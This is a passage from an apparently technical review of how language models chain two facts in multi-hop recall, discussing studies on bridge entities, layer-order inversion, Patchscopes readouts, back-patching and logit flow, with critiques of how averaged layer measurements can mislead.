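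Zhang and colleagues compared the layer-5 state for an entity reached as a bridge with the layer-1 state for the same entity given as a token, using their own models. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.0028 in the ordinary model and 0.8132 in the one with shared weights. The ordinary model's upper layers still use the bridge state successfully when the second fact is a combined one, but the near-zero similarity suggests that the lower layers, which hold the standalone facts, could not process it as they process a token.

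Inserting a state into another prompt can therefore fail for two reasons. When the state is inserted early, the lower layers may contain the second fact but be unable to use the state to retrieve it. A late insertion may fail because the upper layers do not contain that fact, even if they can use the state.

In a pretrained model, an experimenter could take the state at t1 in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and insert it at "Lennon" in "The spouse of John Lennon is", trying several pairs of layers. As in ordinary activation patching, taking the state from a prompt about a Beyoncé song should change the answer to "Jay-Z". It is safer if that prompt doesn't ask about a spouse.

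### A repair that may create a shortcut

Lin and colleagues suggest that the inserted states failed because nothing in the training data required the model to represent Lennon similarly as an answer and as an input. They added examples in which the model receives a bridge entity and must output the same entity, a task they call the identity bridge. Models trained this way could answer two-hop queries even when the training data contained none. Accuracy was close to 100% with one first-hop relation but fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. When they included the extra examples for only some bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the proportion of entities included.

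However, a model can succeed here without chaining facts. Lin and colleagues also studied a one-layer model that gives each input token a fixed list of scores and adds the lists together. The invented numbers below show how such a model can answer the running example.

| Input | "Lennon" | "Beyoncé" | "Ono" | "Jay-Z" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "performer" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
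| "spouse" | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for "Imagine performer" | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for "Imagine performer spouse" | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Both totals favour the right name, but the model never looks up Lennon's spouse. It relies on the score of 1 that "Imagine" gives to "Ono", although no training example linked the two. The identity examples make this link possible because, with them, the input "Lennon" must raise the score of "Lennon" and, when "spouse" follows, of "Ono". "Imagine" must also raise the score of "Lennon", and training tends to find solutions that reuse the same pattern of scores, so "Imagine" raises the score of "Ono" too. Lin and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that this model succeeds with the identity examples and fails without them when there is one relation per hop.

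As relations were added, the accuracy of a standard GPT-2 model fell in much the same way, and the researchers conclude that it tends to use a shortcut too. Similar curves are only indirect evidence of a similar mechanism. Inserting states into the repaired model wouldn't settle the matter, because a state from "Imagine performer" could carry the song's own preference for Ono. Training from scratch rules out memorised answers, but the model can still learn a shortcut from the separate facts.

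Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights brought the states for e1 r1 closer to those for e2, and accuracy fell less as the number of relations grew. These models may come closer to using the result of the first hop as an input to the second.

### What may not carry over to pretrained models

Readouts are easier in these models. Wang and colleagues used about 2,200 tokens, so a randomly ranked token would reach the top ten about once in 220 readings, compared with once in 5,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Every entity in their main experiments was also a single token. In a variant with two-token names, built from 50 first names and 50 last names, the model still learned new chains of combined facts, but more slowly. After grokking, a linear probe recovered the second token of the bridge entity's name perfectly from layer 5, so longer names are not an obstacle in principle.

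All of these prompts follow fixed templates. The bridge entity was at r1 when the prompt's order was e1 r1 r2, but at the final space when the question named the person last. The layer numbers are also specific to models with 8 or 12 layers.

Each fact also appears about equally often in the training data, whereas ordinary text mentions Lennon's marriage far more often than an obscure singer's. Pretrained models have no known counterpart to the clean split between combined and standalone facts, because nobody can say which facts their training text used as a second hop.

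Real collections of facts may also contain too few chains. Zhang and colleagues cite a threshold of about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact for grokking, and a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of real questions. To reach a ratio of 7.2 with real facts, they had to select a dense part of Wikidata around 100 well-connected people. Their shared-weight GPT-2 model then scored 79% on chains with a standalone second fact and 66% on chains where both facts were standalone.

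Pretrained models may already have the ability that the identity bridge supplies. Lin and colleagues found that checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model, could reliably repeat bridge entities from Yang and colleagues' TwoHopFact dataset. They also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts from that dataset. When this led to a correct two-hop answer, the same answer became more likely on prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". This suggests a direct link between source and answer, but the model could still be chaining the facts, as with Biran and colleagues' damaged prompts.

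## Interpreting the order of entities across layers

In small models trained on invented facts, each entity in a chain appears at a deeper layer than the one before. To test whether pretrained models do the same, researchers compare the layers at which the bridge entity and the answer become decodable. The result depends heavily on how they summarise their measurements.

### From readings to a layer profile

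Suppose an experimenter reads one position at every layer for $N$ queries, looking for one entity. Let $y_q(\ell)$ be 1 if the method recovers the entity for query $q$ at layer $\ell$ and 0 if it does not, and let $f_q$ be the first layer with a 1. Two different curves follow from the same data:

$$s(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q y_q(\ell), \qquad F(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \mathbf{1}[f_q \le \ell].$$

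The first curve shows the share of queries in which the entity is decodable at a given layer, and it falls if later layers overwrite the entity. The second curve shows the share in which the entity has been decodable at that layer or an earlier one, so it never falls and ends at the share of queries in which the method found the entity at any layer. Papers often report only the mean of $f_q$, the first layer at which the entity is decodable in query $q$, and this mean leaves out queries in which the entity is never decodable.

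Dividing a layer's number by the model's total number of layers makes it possible to compare models of different depths. Layer 27, for example, is 84% of the way up Llama 2 7B but only 34% of the way up Llama 3 70B. This method assumes that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers, which has some support. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from the layers of one Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. It is less certain whether the same holds between families, such as Llama and Pythia.

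### First appearances in six models

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity (e2) at both positions and for the answer (e3) at the last position. The table gives the mean first layer at which Patchscopes found each entity in queries that each model answered correctly, with the fraction of depth in brackets. It also gives the share of queries in which Patchscopes found the entity.

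| Model | e2 at t1 | Found | e2 at t2 | Found | e3 at t2 | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 (28%) | 56% | 15.3 (48%) | 41% | 16.2 (51%) | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 (19%) | 49% | 18.2 (46%) | 34% | 16.9 (42%) | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 (28%) | 46% | 14.3 (45%) | 37% | 13.5 (42%) | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 (34%) | 63% | 35.2 (44%) | 46% | 30.7 (38%) | 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 (17%) | 75% | 11.4 (36%) | 75% | 14.1 (44%) | 80% |
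| Pythia 12B | 5.0 (14%) | 73% | 12.2 (34%) | 66% | 13.5 (38%) | 77% |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at t1 in earlier layers than the answer does at t2. The gap ranges from 3.6 layers in Llama 3 70B to 9.2 in Llama 2 13B. Biran and colleagues take this as evidence for their sequential pathway, with the first hop at t1 and the second at t2. They add that the bridge entity appears at t2 in clearly higher layers than at t1, as expected if it had to move from t1 to t2.

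The last two pairs of columns fit this account less well. If the model moves Lennon to t2 and then looks up his spouse there, Lennon should be decodable at t2 before Ono. But in Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, the answer is, on average, decodable at t2 before the bridge entity.

A sequential model could still produce this pattern if an attention head retrieved the spouse while moving information from t1. The averaging could also produce it.

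### How an average can reverse the order

Consider four invented queries, with the first layer at which a reader finds each entity.

| Query | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 14 |
| C | 20 | never |
| D | never | 4 |
| Mean of the layers found | 11.3 | 10 |

In both queries where the reader found both entities, the bridge entity came six layers before the answer. The means suggest the opposite order, with the answer 1.3 layers earlier, because they cover different queries and include a late reading in C and an early one in D.

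In Llama 2 13B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t2 in 34% of the correct queries and the answer in 71%. It must therefore have found both in between 5% and 34% of the correct queries, so the published averages of 18.2 and 16.9 may come largely from queries where only one of the two was found.

Unequal sensitivity can also reverse the apparent order of entities, even if no query is missing. Suppose a 32-layer model represents Lennon at t2 from layer 8 onwards, and each layer's reading has a 10% chance of recovering him. It represents Ono from layer 12, and each reading has a 50% chance of recovering her. If the readings are independent, the first successful one comes at about layer 15 for Lennon and layer 13 for Ono, on average. Lennon therefore seems to appear after Ono because he is harder to read, although the model represents him four layers earlier.

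Results from the six models hint at this. In the three models where the answer came first at t2, Patchscopes found the answer about twice as often as the bridge entity. In the two Pythia models, it found them at more similar rates, and the bridge entity came first. Llama 2 7B falls in between, with rates of 73% and 41%, and six models are too few to be sure.

The best remedy is to compare the two entities within each query. In the invented data, the bridge entity came first in two queries and the answer came first in none. One query had only a bridge reading, and one had only an answer reading. Plotting $F(\ell)$ for each entity over all four queries also shows the timing. By layer 10, the reader has found the bridge entity in 50% of queries and the answer in 25%, but by layer 14 the figures are 50% and 75%.

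Experimenters also have to say how they handle cases marked "never". Dropping them is acceptable if the report gives their number. Assigning them to layer 33, one above the model's top layer, keeps every query, but the averages become 16.75 for the bridge entity and 15.75 for the answer, which is still the wrong order for A and B. It is also a strong assumption, since the entity may have been present but undetected.

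### Answers that appear before the first bridge

Two-hop queries have only one bridge entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used longer chains from MQuAKE, a public set of questions that need up to four facts and have every intermediate entity labelled. They tested GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers). For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly along with all the separate single-hop questions, a stricter rule than Biran and colleagues used. This left 408 questions for GPT-J, only 42 of them with four hops, and 1,214 for Llama 3 8B.

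They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the source entity and the last token of the question. They number entities from zero, so their e1 is the first bridge entity and their e4 is the answer to a four-hop question. The table compares the mean first layer at which Patchscopes decodes the first bridge entity from the source entity's last token with the mean first layer at which it decodes the answer from the question's last token.

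| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In four-hop questions on Llama 3 8B, the answer appears at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity at 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and argue that it contradicts any account in which the model resolves the hops one after another.

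It is the only one of the six comparisons that is inverted on these averages. Inversions are more common when later bridge entities are included. For three-hop questions on Llama 3 8B, for instance, the answer at the last position (4.64) also precedes the second bridge entity at the source position (7.41). At the last position alone, the order for four-hop questions is fully reversed in both models. In Llama 3 8B, the three bridge entities appear at layers 19.43, 13.18 and 6.08, and the answer at 4.24.

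Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two-hop questions, which holds for the averages but not for their own paired comparison. In that comparison, they counted how often the answer came strictly before the first bridge entity among the Llama 3 8B questions in which both were decodable.

| Hops | Questions with both entities | Answer strictly first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% | 31.5% to 43.3% |
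| Three | 185 | 46.0% | 38.9% to 53.1% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% | 61.0% to 77.4% |

Over a third of the two-hop questions invert the usual order, even though the mean first layers are 5.5 layers apart in that order. The share of inversions clearly rises with the number of hops, and this is better evidence than the averages because it compares layers within each question. However, the pairs cover only 42% of the correct two-hop questions and the same share of the four-hop ones.

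### What filtering changes

Liu and colleagues recognised that Patchscopes can produce near-random text from early layers, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. If one of these is the answer, the estimated first layer for that answer is too early. They therefore measured how similar each generated text was to the original question and discarded the least similar 90%, either across the whole dataset or separately for each question.

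The four-hop inversion on Llama 3 8B remains under both filters, but the gap is smaller. With the filter across the dataset, the answer appears at layer 5.76 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.93, a difference of 0.17 layers. With the filter for each question, the figures are 5.10 and 5.88.

Some other averages move much more. With the first filter, the answer's mean first layer at the source position rises from 4.64 to 10.26, so many of its earliest readings there came from text that had little to do with the question. The second bridge entity's mean at the same position falls from 5.59 to 3.33. The filter only removes text, so it can't make the first hit in any question come earlier. The average can fall only because some questions with later hits lost all their hits and dropped out, just as queries C and D each dropped out of one average in the invented data.

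The filters may also keep the wrong text, because similarity to the question does not rule out a guess prompted by the relation words. For example, a generated sentence about Paris being a capital resembles any question that asks for a capital, whatever the question is about.

### The recall-and-extract account

To explain the early answers, Liu and colleagues extend Geva and colleagues' account of one-hop facts. They propose that the shallow MLP layers recall a broad range of related entities and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them. Recall happens "vertically" as a vector passes up through the layers at one position, and "horizontally" as later tokens add context. By the end of a question, the relation words and the source entity together may lead the model to recall the answer before it has identified every bridge entity.

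They express this as a sum over routes. If $x$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $\pi$ a route through the model, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(a \mid \pi, x).$$

A model can answer a multi-hop question by following the chain hop by hop or by recalling the answer directly. The chained route's chance of success is the product of the success rates of its hops. Suppose this route has a weight of 0.8 and each hop succeeds 70% of the time, while the direct route has a weight of 0.2 and succeeds half the time. For two hops, the chained route contributes $0.8 \times 0.7^2 = 0.39$ and the direct route contributes $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$, so the direct route supplies 20% of the correct answers. For four hops, the chained contribution falls to 0.19 and the direct route supplies 34%.

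This would help explain why inversion becomes more common in longer chains. Selection may also play a part, because the study measures order only in questions that the model got right. When the chain is long, the model will have answered a larger share of these by the direct route, even if it treats short and long questions the same way.

The account can fit nearly any order, because nobody has measured the weights of the routes. Liu and colleagues treat the usual sequential pattern as the most probable route, not as an error. They also found signs of it at the source position, where the model's state during a multi-hop question first resembled its state during the first single-hop question, then gradually came to resemble its states during the later ones.

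### Does an early reading show early computation?

By a mean first layer of 4.24, the model would barely have finished a chain of four lookups, even if each lookup took one layer and moving information between positions took none. A completed chain therefore can't explain most of these readings, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

The answer could come from the relation words alone. If a question asks for a continent, a reader that outputs a continent at random will be right one time in seven. With 96 tries per source layer, it would almost always be right at least once. The answer would then be counted as decodable at layer 4, although the vector contained no information about the source entity.

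With Patchscopes, the vector passes through more layers in the second prompt, and those layers could also complete the computation. Or the model might really have a direct link from the source entity to the answer.

Changing the source entity would distinguish the first possibility from the other two. The experimenter keeps the relation words, substitutes a source that leads to another continent, and searches for the original answer again. If that answer appears as often as before, the early reading gives no evidence about the chain.

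Liu and colleagues used a different test to measure whether early states matter for the answer. They added random noise to the input vector of the source entity and saved the resulting states throughout the model. Then they copied these states, one position and layer at a time, into a run without noise and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Because they added noise only to the source entity, a copied state at the last token differs from the normal one only in what it received, directly or indirectly, from that entity.

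In GPT-J, copying noisy states into the last few tokens at shallow layers did more damage than copying them into the source position, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, intervening at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than intervening at the source. Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall acts like an intuition that can change the final choice, and that weaker models depend on it more.

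This result fits poorly with the layer profiles. The four-hop answer appears first in Llama 3 8B, the model in which the shallow states at the end of the question matter least. GPT-J depends more on those states, but its four-hop answer doesn't appear until layer 9.47, well after the first bridge entity. If early readings of the answer were driving the prediction, one would expect the two measures to agree better. At the last tokens, GPT-J may be using the name of the source entity, which attention can copy to nearby tokens within a few layers.

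The inversion results show that entities do not always first appear in a strict order across layers, but they do not show that the model computes the answer to a four-hop question in its first five layers.

### Arithmetic steps that keep their order

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a case where the order is much clearer. For the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top rank one after another, starting with 21 at around layer 71 on the scale from 0 to 100. Patching each value changed the answer at the same depths, so the values appear in the lens in the order the model uses them.

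Before layer 71, however, all three numbers had been rising in the rankings together, starting about a third of the way through the model. The clear order depends on a strict threshold. Measuring when each number first entered the top 1,000 might have shown no order, or even the reverse. The early rise could reflect rough estimates of the answer's size, or the lens may tend to raise all number tokens at once.

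Patchscopes has no comparable rank threshold and counts a single success among many generated texts as sufficient, so it is closer to the loose criterion than the strict one. The arithmetic result and layer-order inversion may therefore disagree partly because the arithmetic study compares the layers at which each value becomes dominant, while the inversion result compares the layers at which each entity is first detected.

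The tasks also differ: a model is unlikely to have memorised this particular sum, so it probably has to calculate it, but it may have memorised the answer to a question about a famous singer's wife. For factual questions, the closest evidence of order in the Claude models is that swapping the bridge entity takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

Even the arithmetic is partly parallel. Gurnee and colleagues traced the same calculation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a component for "doubled" that fed into 42. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the model's answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model had apparently merged "times" and "2" into one operation before applying it to 21. In the same way, a model might prepare the relation "spouse" while it is still identifying the singer. The values would then appear in order even though the model had done part of the second hop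 during the first.

### Whether longer chains reach deeper layers

If a model resolves hops one after another, each extra hop should need extra layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 models. They skipped each layer in turn at the earlier tokens and measured how much this changed what higher layers computed at later tokens, then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these effects. On MQuAKE, they found no evidence that questions with more hops relied on deeper layers.

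They also replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to see for how many layers the model kept using that token. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model and very little afterwards, and tokens from later steps did not stay important for more layers. The results for a two-hop question were less clear.

These results are evidence against the model spreading its hops gradually across the whole network, but they don't rule out that it performs the hops in order. The depth score measures only effects on later tokens, so it can miss a lookup that the last position makes for its own prediction. The model may also copy all the numbers in a problem to the last position by the middle layers and combine them there in order, in which case replacing the original tokens after that would not hurt the prediction.

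A more controlled study, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), found some support for the sequential prediction. It gave models short family stories with 2 to 10 hops, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Each answer was a single token such as "daughter". In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens began to show the correct answer several layers earlier for stories with few hops than for stories with many. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

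Curth and colleagues also tested at which layers information reaches the final token. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", then ran the altered story with the original vector restored at a single token and layer. If restoring the changed word brings back the original prediction, the final token has not yet taken in everything it needs from that word. When restoring the final token brings the prediction back, that token already has the information. Pretrained models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer, mainly by starting earlier. The effect was clearer in models the researchers had trained further on the task.

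The stories state every fact, so the models did not have to recall any. The results with these stories show that some models spread longer chains over more layers. This makes a sequential route plausible for recalled facts but does not establish it.

### Telling the routes apart

Besides the sequential and direct routes to "Yoko Ono", a model could take a parallel one. The word "spouse" would activate several famous spouses while the model is still identifying the singer, and the model would then select the one who fits Lennon. Layer order alone can't distinguish the parallel route from the direct one, because both allow Ono to appear before Lennon.

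The table shows the results expected from each route working alone. "Early" means at t2, in layers before Lennon is decodable at either position.

| Test | Sequential | Parallel | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the early layers | No sign of Ono | Ono among other famous spouses | Ono, but few other spouses |
| Put a Beyoncé song in the prompt and read the same layers | No sign of Ono | Ono still on the list | Ono disappears |
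| Keep the prompt and swap Lennon's representation for Beyoncé's | Answer becomes "Jay-Z" | Answer becomes "Jay-Z" | Answer stays "Yoko Ono" |
| Remove any trace of Ono from the early layers | Answer unchanged | "Yoko Ono" becomes less likely | "Yoko Ono" becomes less likely |

The swap distinguishes the direct route from the other two, provided that the same swap also works on a one-hop question about Lennon's spouse. The early readings distinguish the sequential route from the parallel one. A readout that detects too many or too few entities will distort the first two rows, so the experimenter should also search for the spouses of singers unrelated to the query.

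Real models probably combine these routes. If "Jay-Z" has a probability of 0.4 after a swap and "Yoko Ono" has 0.3, reporting both probabilities shows roughly how much each route contributes.

Running the swap separately on queries with different layer orders would be especially useful. Among the 258 two-hop questions that Liu and colleagues could compare on Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared before the bridge entity in about 96. If swapping the bridge entity changed the answer just as often in those 96 as in the rest, an early answer would be weak evidence that the model had bypassed the bridge entity. If the swap mostly failed to change the answer in those 96, layer order would be an easy way to find queries that the model answers by a shortcut.

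## Explaining failed two-hop answers

Models often fail a two-hop query even when they can recall both facts. Liu and colleagues' counts for MQuAKE imply that when Llama 3 8B could recall each fact separately, it failed 41% of two-hop questions and 59% of those with three or four hops. For GPT-J, the figures were 56% for two hops, 73% for three and 81% for four. Comparing the layer profiles of failed and successful queries may show which step went wrong.

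### The bridge entity may appear too late

Biran and colleagues argue that the model fails because it identifies Lennon only after the layers that could retrieve his spouse have run. If this explains most failures, the bridge entity should appear at t1 in later layers for two-hop queries the model gets wrong than for those it gets right. The table compares the two groups, using Patchscopes to decode the hidden states. Its last column gives the share of failed queries for which Patchscopes decoded the correct answer at t2.

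| Model | e2 at t1, correct: mean first layer | e2 at t1, incorrect: mean first layer | e2 found, correct | e2 found, incorrect | e3 found at t2, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 49% | 48% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 75% | 78% | 65% |
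| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 73% | 61% | 52% |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the bridge entity generally appears later in the incorrect cases, but this clearly holds for only some of the models. The mean layer rises by 3.0 in Llama 3 8B, 2.1 in Llama 3 70B and 1.3 in Pythia 12B. It barely changes in Llama 2 7B and falls slightly in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

The small differences could be noise. If the layer where the bridge entity first appears varied between queries with a standard deviation of six layers, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 1.3 layers for Llama 2 7B, given the number of queries in each group. The gap in Llama 3 8B is too large to attribute to noise of this size, but the mean alone is not enough to tell how many failures the delay explains. The mean would be the same if Lennon appeared three layers late in every failed query or 15 layers late in a fifth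 of them and on time in the rest.

In Llama 2 7B and Pythia 12B, the share of queries in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity at all fell by 15 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Some failed two-hop answers may therefore occur because the model doesn't recall the entity, rather than because it recalls it late.

The last column is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Patchscopes decoded the correct answer at t2 in 33% to 65% of the queries that the models got wrong. Some of these may be false positives, or the model may have completed the second hop while processing the Patchscopes prompt. If the rest are genuine, the model retrieved the correct answer but output something else, so resolving the bridge entity too late can't be the whole explanation.

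In Llama 3 8B's incorrect group, the first detected transfer from t1 to t2 also comes well before the bridge entity appears at t1 (on average, layer 7.5 versus layer 11.9). Information may be moving from the song's position to t2 before that position encodes Lennon, but the looser knockout test for failed queries could also produce this gap.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to upper layers that cannot apply the second fact. This explanation does not require a delay, so it would fit the three pretrained models in which the timing hardly differs, but the evidence for it comes from small models trained from scratch.

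### Back-patching

To test their hypothesis, Biran and colleagues gave early layers access to the result of later ones. They call this back-patching, and it works as follows:

1. Run the failed prompt and save the vector at t1 or t2 after a source layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and replace the vector at the same position after an earlier target layer, such as layer 8, with the saved one.
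3. Let the remaining layers run and generate an answer with greedy decoding.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of source and target layers.

In a 32-layer model, the saved vector in this example has already passed through 20 layers and now passes through another 24. Patching t1 also lets t2 read the layer-20 vector from layer 9 onwards, instead of from layer 21. Biran and colleagues reason that the early layers must be able to retrieve facts because they regularly resolve the first hop.

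The table gives the share of previously failed queries for which back-patching produced the correct answer.

| Model | Back-patching t1 | Back-patching t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

A query counts as a success if at least one pair of layers produces the correct answer. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ pairs in which the target is below the source, or 496 pairs for 32 layers and 3,160 for 80. The experimenter uses the known answer to pick the winning pair, so these success rates are far above what anyone could achieve on new questions. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some patches work.

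They also report that all the originally correct answers stayed correct after back-patching. Under the same rule, this means only that at least one pair of source and target layers kept each answer correct. Copying a vector down by a single layer may change too little to affect the answer, so the 100% figure doesn't show that back-patching is harmless.

The layers where back-patching succeeded give mixed support to the hypothesis. For t1 in Llama 2 13B, it worked best with sources in the lower layers, which Biran and colleagues interpret as improving the model's chance of completing the first hop. Under their hypothesis, however, the model has already identified Lennon, and back-patching gives it another chance to retrieve his wife's name. For t2, back-patching worked best with sources in the upper layers and targets in the lower ones. A late vector at t2 may already encode "Yoko Ono", in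 which case copying it to a lower layer could strengthen an answer the model had already found.

### Recovered reasoning or a lucky patch?

A patch can also produce the right answer by accident. Suppose a model slightly prefers "Cynthia" to "Yoko Ono". Almost any disturbance that weakens "Cynthia" could put "Yoko Ono" first, whether or not the model chained the two facts. If each of 496 pairs had a 0.1% chance of such an accident, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

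$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%.$$

This is close to the result for Llama 2 7B. As with repeated Patchscopes tries, the pairs aren't fully independent, so the true chance at that error rate would be lower. But a failed query where the correct answer was already a close second could have a much higher error rate.

The most direct control would repeat the whole search with vectors that contain no information about Lennon. The experimenter could use the vector from a query about another singer, or add a random change of the same size as the original patch, and count a success if any pair yields "Yoko Ono". If back-patching succeeds on 41% of queries, luck explains little of the result when the control succeeds on 5%, but most of it when the control reaches 35%.

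To correct for selecting the best pair of layers, the experimenter could choose the layers on one set of queries and test them on another. The experimenter could also replace Lennon with Beyoncé in the saved vector to check that the repaired answer depends on him. If back-patching restores the chain, the answer should change to "Jay-Z".

Biran and colleagues report none of these controls, but two later studies partly address them. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) fixed the layers in advance, copying from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, and used a classifier to decide which positions to patch. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, this raised the share of correct answers from 18.45% to 23.63%, averaged over three runs. Asking the model to write out its reasoning gave 27.44%.

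The gain is about 6% of the questions the model had failed, compared with the 41% or 42% that Biran and colleagues obtained by trying every pair. The percentages come from different sets of questions, and a model may fail a MuSiQue question because it doesn't know one of the facts. Even so, a fixed pair seems to help much less than the best pair.

The classifier also selected every position except one or two, such as the start-of-text marker, so the method effectively ran layers 9 to 15 twice on nearly the whole prompt. The gain could therefore come from any extra processing, not from moving a bridge entity to where the model can use it. Zhang and colleagues' shared-weight models also run the same layers twice. A Llama-style version trained on real facts answered 74% of chains that ended in a standalone fact, but these models had learned to use the second pass.

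*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applied back-patching to the image tokens of vision-language models, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the gap to the same tasks posed in text. The proposed explanation is that late layers represent images in a more text-like form. To check whether the gain came from extra computation instead, the study also back-patched the text versions of the prompts, where extra computation alone should help too. This control can separate the effect of better representations from that of additional processing, but it does not address the choice of the best layer pair.

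### When the bridge entity beats the answer

Some models fail by giving the bridge entity instead of the answer, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found in three small models. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) propose an explanation in *Back Attention*. They used prompts that name the source entity first, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In this example, the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold.

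Their method, logit flow, divides the model's computation into small parts that they call neurons. An MLP neuron is one column of the sublayer's second matrix, multiplied by its activation, and an attention neuron is a similar piece of a head's output. Each neuron $v$ gets a score for how much it raises the log-probability of the predicted token $s$ when added to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h^{\ell-1} + v) - \log p(s \mid h^{\ell-1}).$$

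Here $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the unembedding matrix gives $s$ when applied to the vector $x$. If a neuron raises "Maria" from 0.10 to 0.12, its score is $\log 1.2 \approx 0.18$.

Early neurons rarely favour the final answer directly, but they can activate later neurons that do. To find these early neurons, Yu and colleagues took the 300 highest-scoring attention neurons and calculated how strongly each earlier MLP neuron would activate them, giving more weight to the more important attention neurons. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows where the prediction comes from.

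For one-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B, the map suggested four stages:

1. **Entity subject enrichment.** MLP neurons at "Mozart" add information related to him.
2. **Entity attribute extraction.** Attention neurons at the same position draw out his attributes, which include both "Maria" and "Leopold".
3. **Relation subject enrichment.** MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last position process these attributes further.
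4. **Relation attribute extraction.** Attention and MLP neurons at those two positions select "Maria".

The first two stages match Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment at the subject. Yu and colleagues place knowledge about the entity alone in roughly layers 7 to 20, and knowledge that combines the entity with the relation in layers 20 to 31.

They then compared the ranks of three candidates in 568 two-hop queries whose source, bridge and answer were all people. Of the three, the correct answer ranked highest in 52.3% of queries, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the answer to a question that skipped the first relation ("Mozart's spouse") in 5.3%. Some other name could have ranked above all three, so these figures are not ordinary accuracy rates.

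In the failed cases, the position of the first relation ("mother") had a stronger influence. This could lead to a wrong answer because the causal mask makes the vector at "mother" the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and in the upper layers that vector already favours "Maria" as an answer. When attention at around layer 28 reads the vector, it transfers a strong preference for "Maria" to the end of the prompt. Layers 28 to 31 can still use "Maria" to raise the score of "Leopold", but by less than the transfer has raised the score of "Maria".

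This explanation partly agrees with the late-resolution hypothesis, since the bridge entity arrives when few layers remain. But here those layers can still retrieve the second fact, and the model fails because the bridge entity competes with the answer. This explanation could also cover failed queries in which Patchscopes finds the correct answer at t2.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the role of the first relation. Logit flow traces the token that the model predicts, so it traces "Maria" in a failed query and would trace "Leopold" in a correct one. The position of "mother" should matter more for "Maria" than for "Leopold", whether or not the model answers correctly. Tracing both names in both failed and correct queries would be fairer. Still, Yu and colleagues report a similar trend with activation patching, and with logit flow in two Llama 3 models.

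A direct test would be to lower the score of "Maria" at the last position in the final few layers. "Leopold" should then rank first if competition caused the failure, whereas some other name should rank first if the model had never retrieved "Leopold".

### Adding attention to later layers

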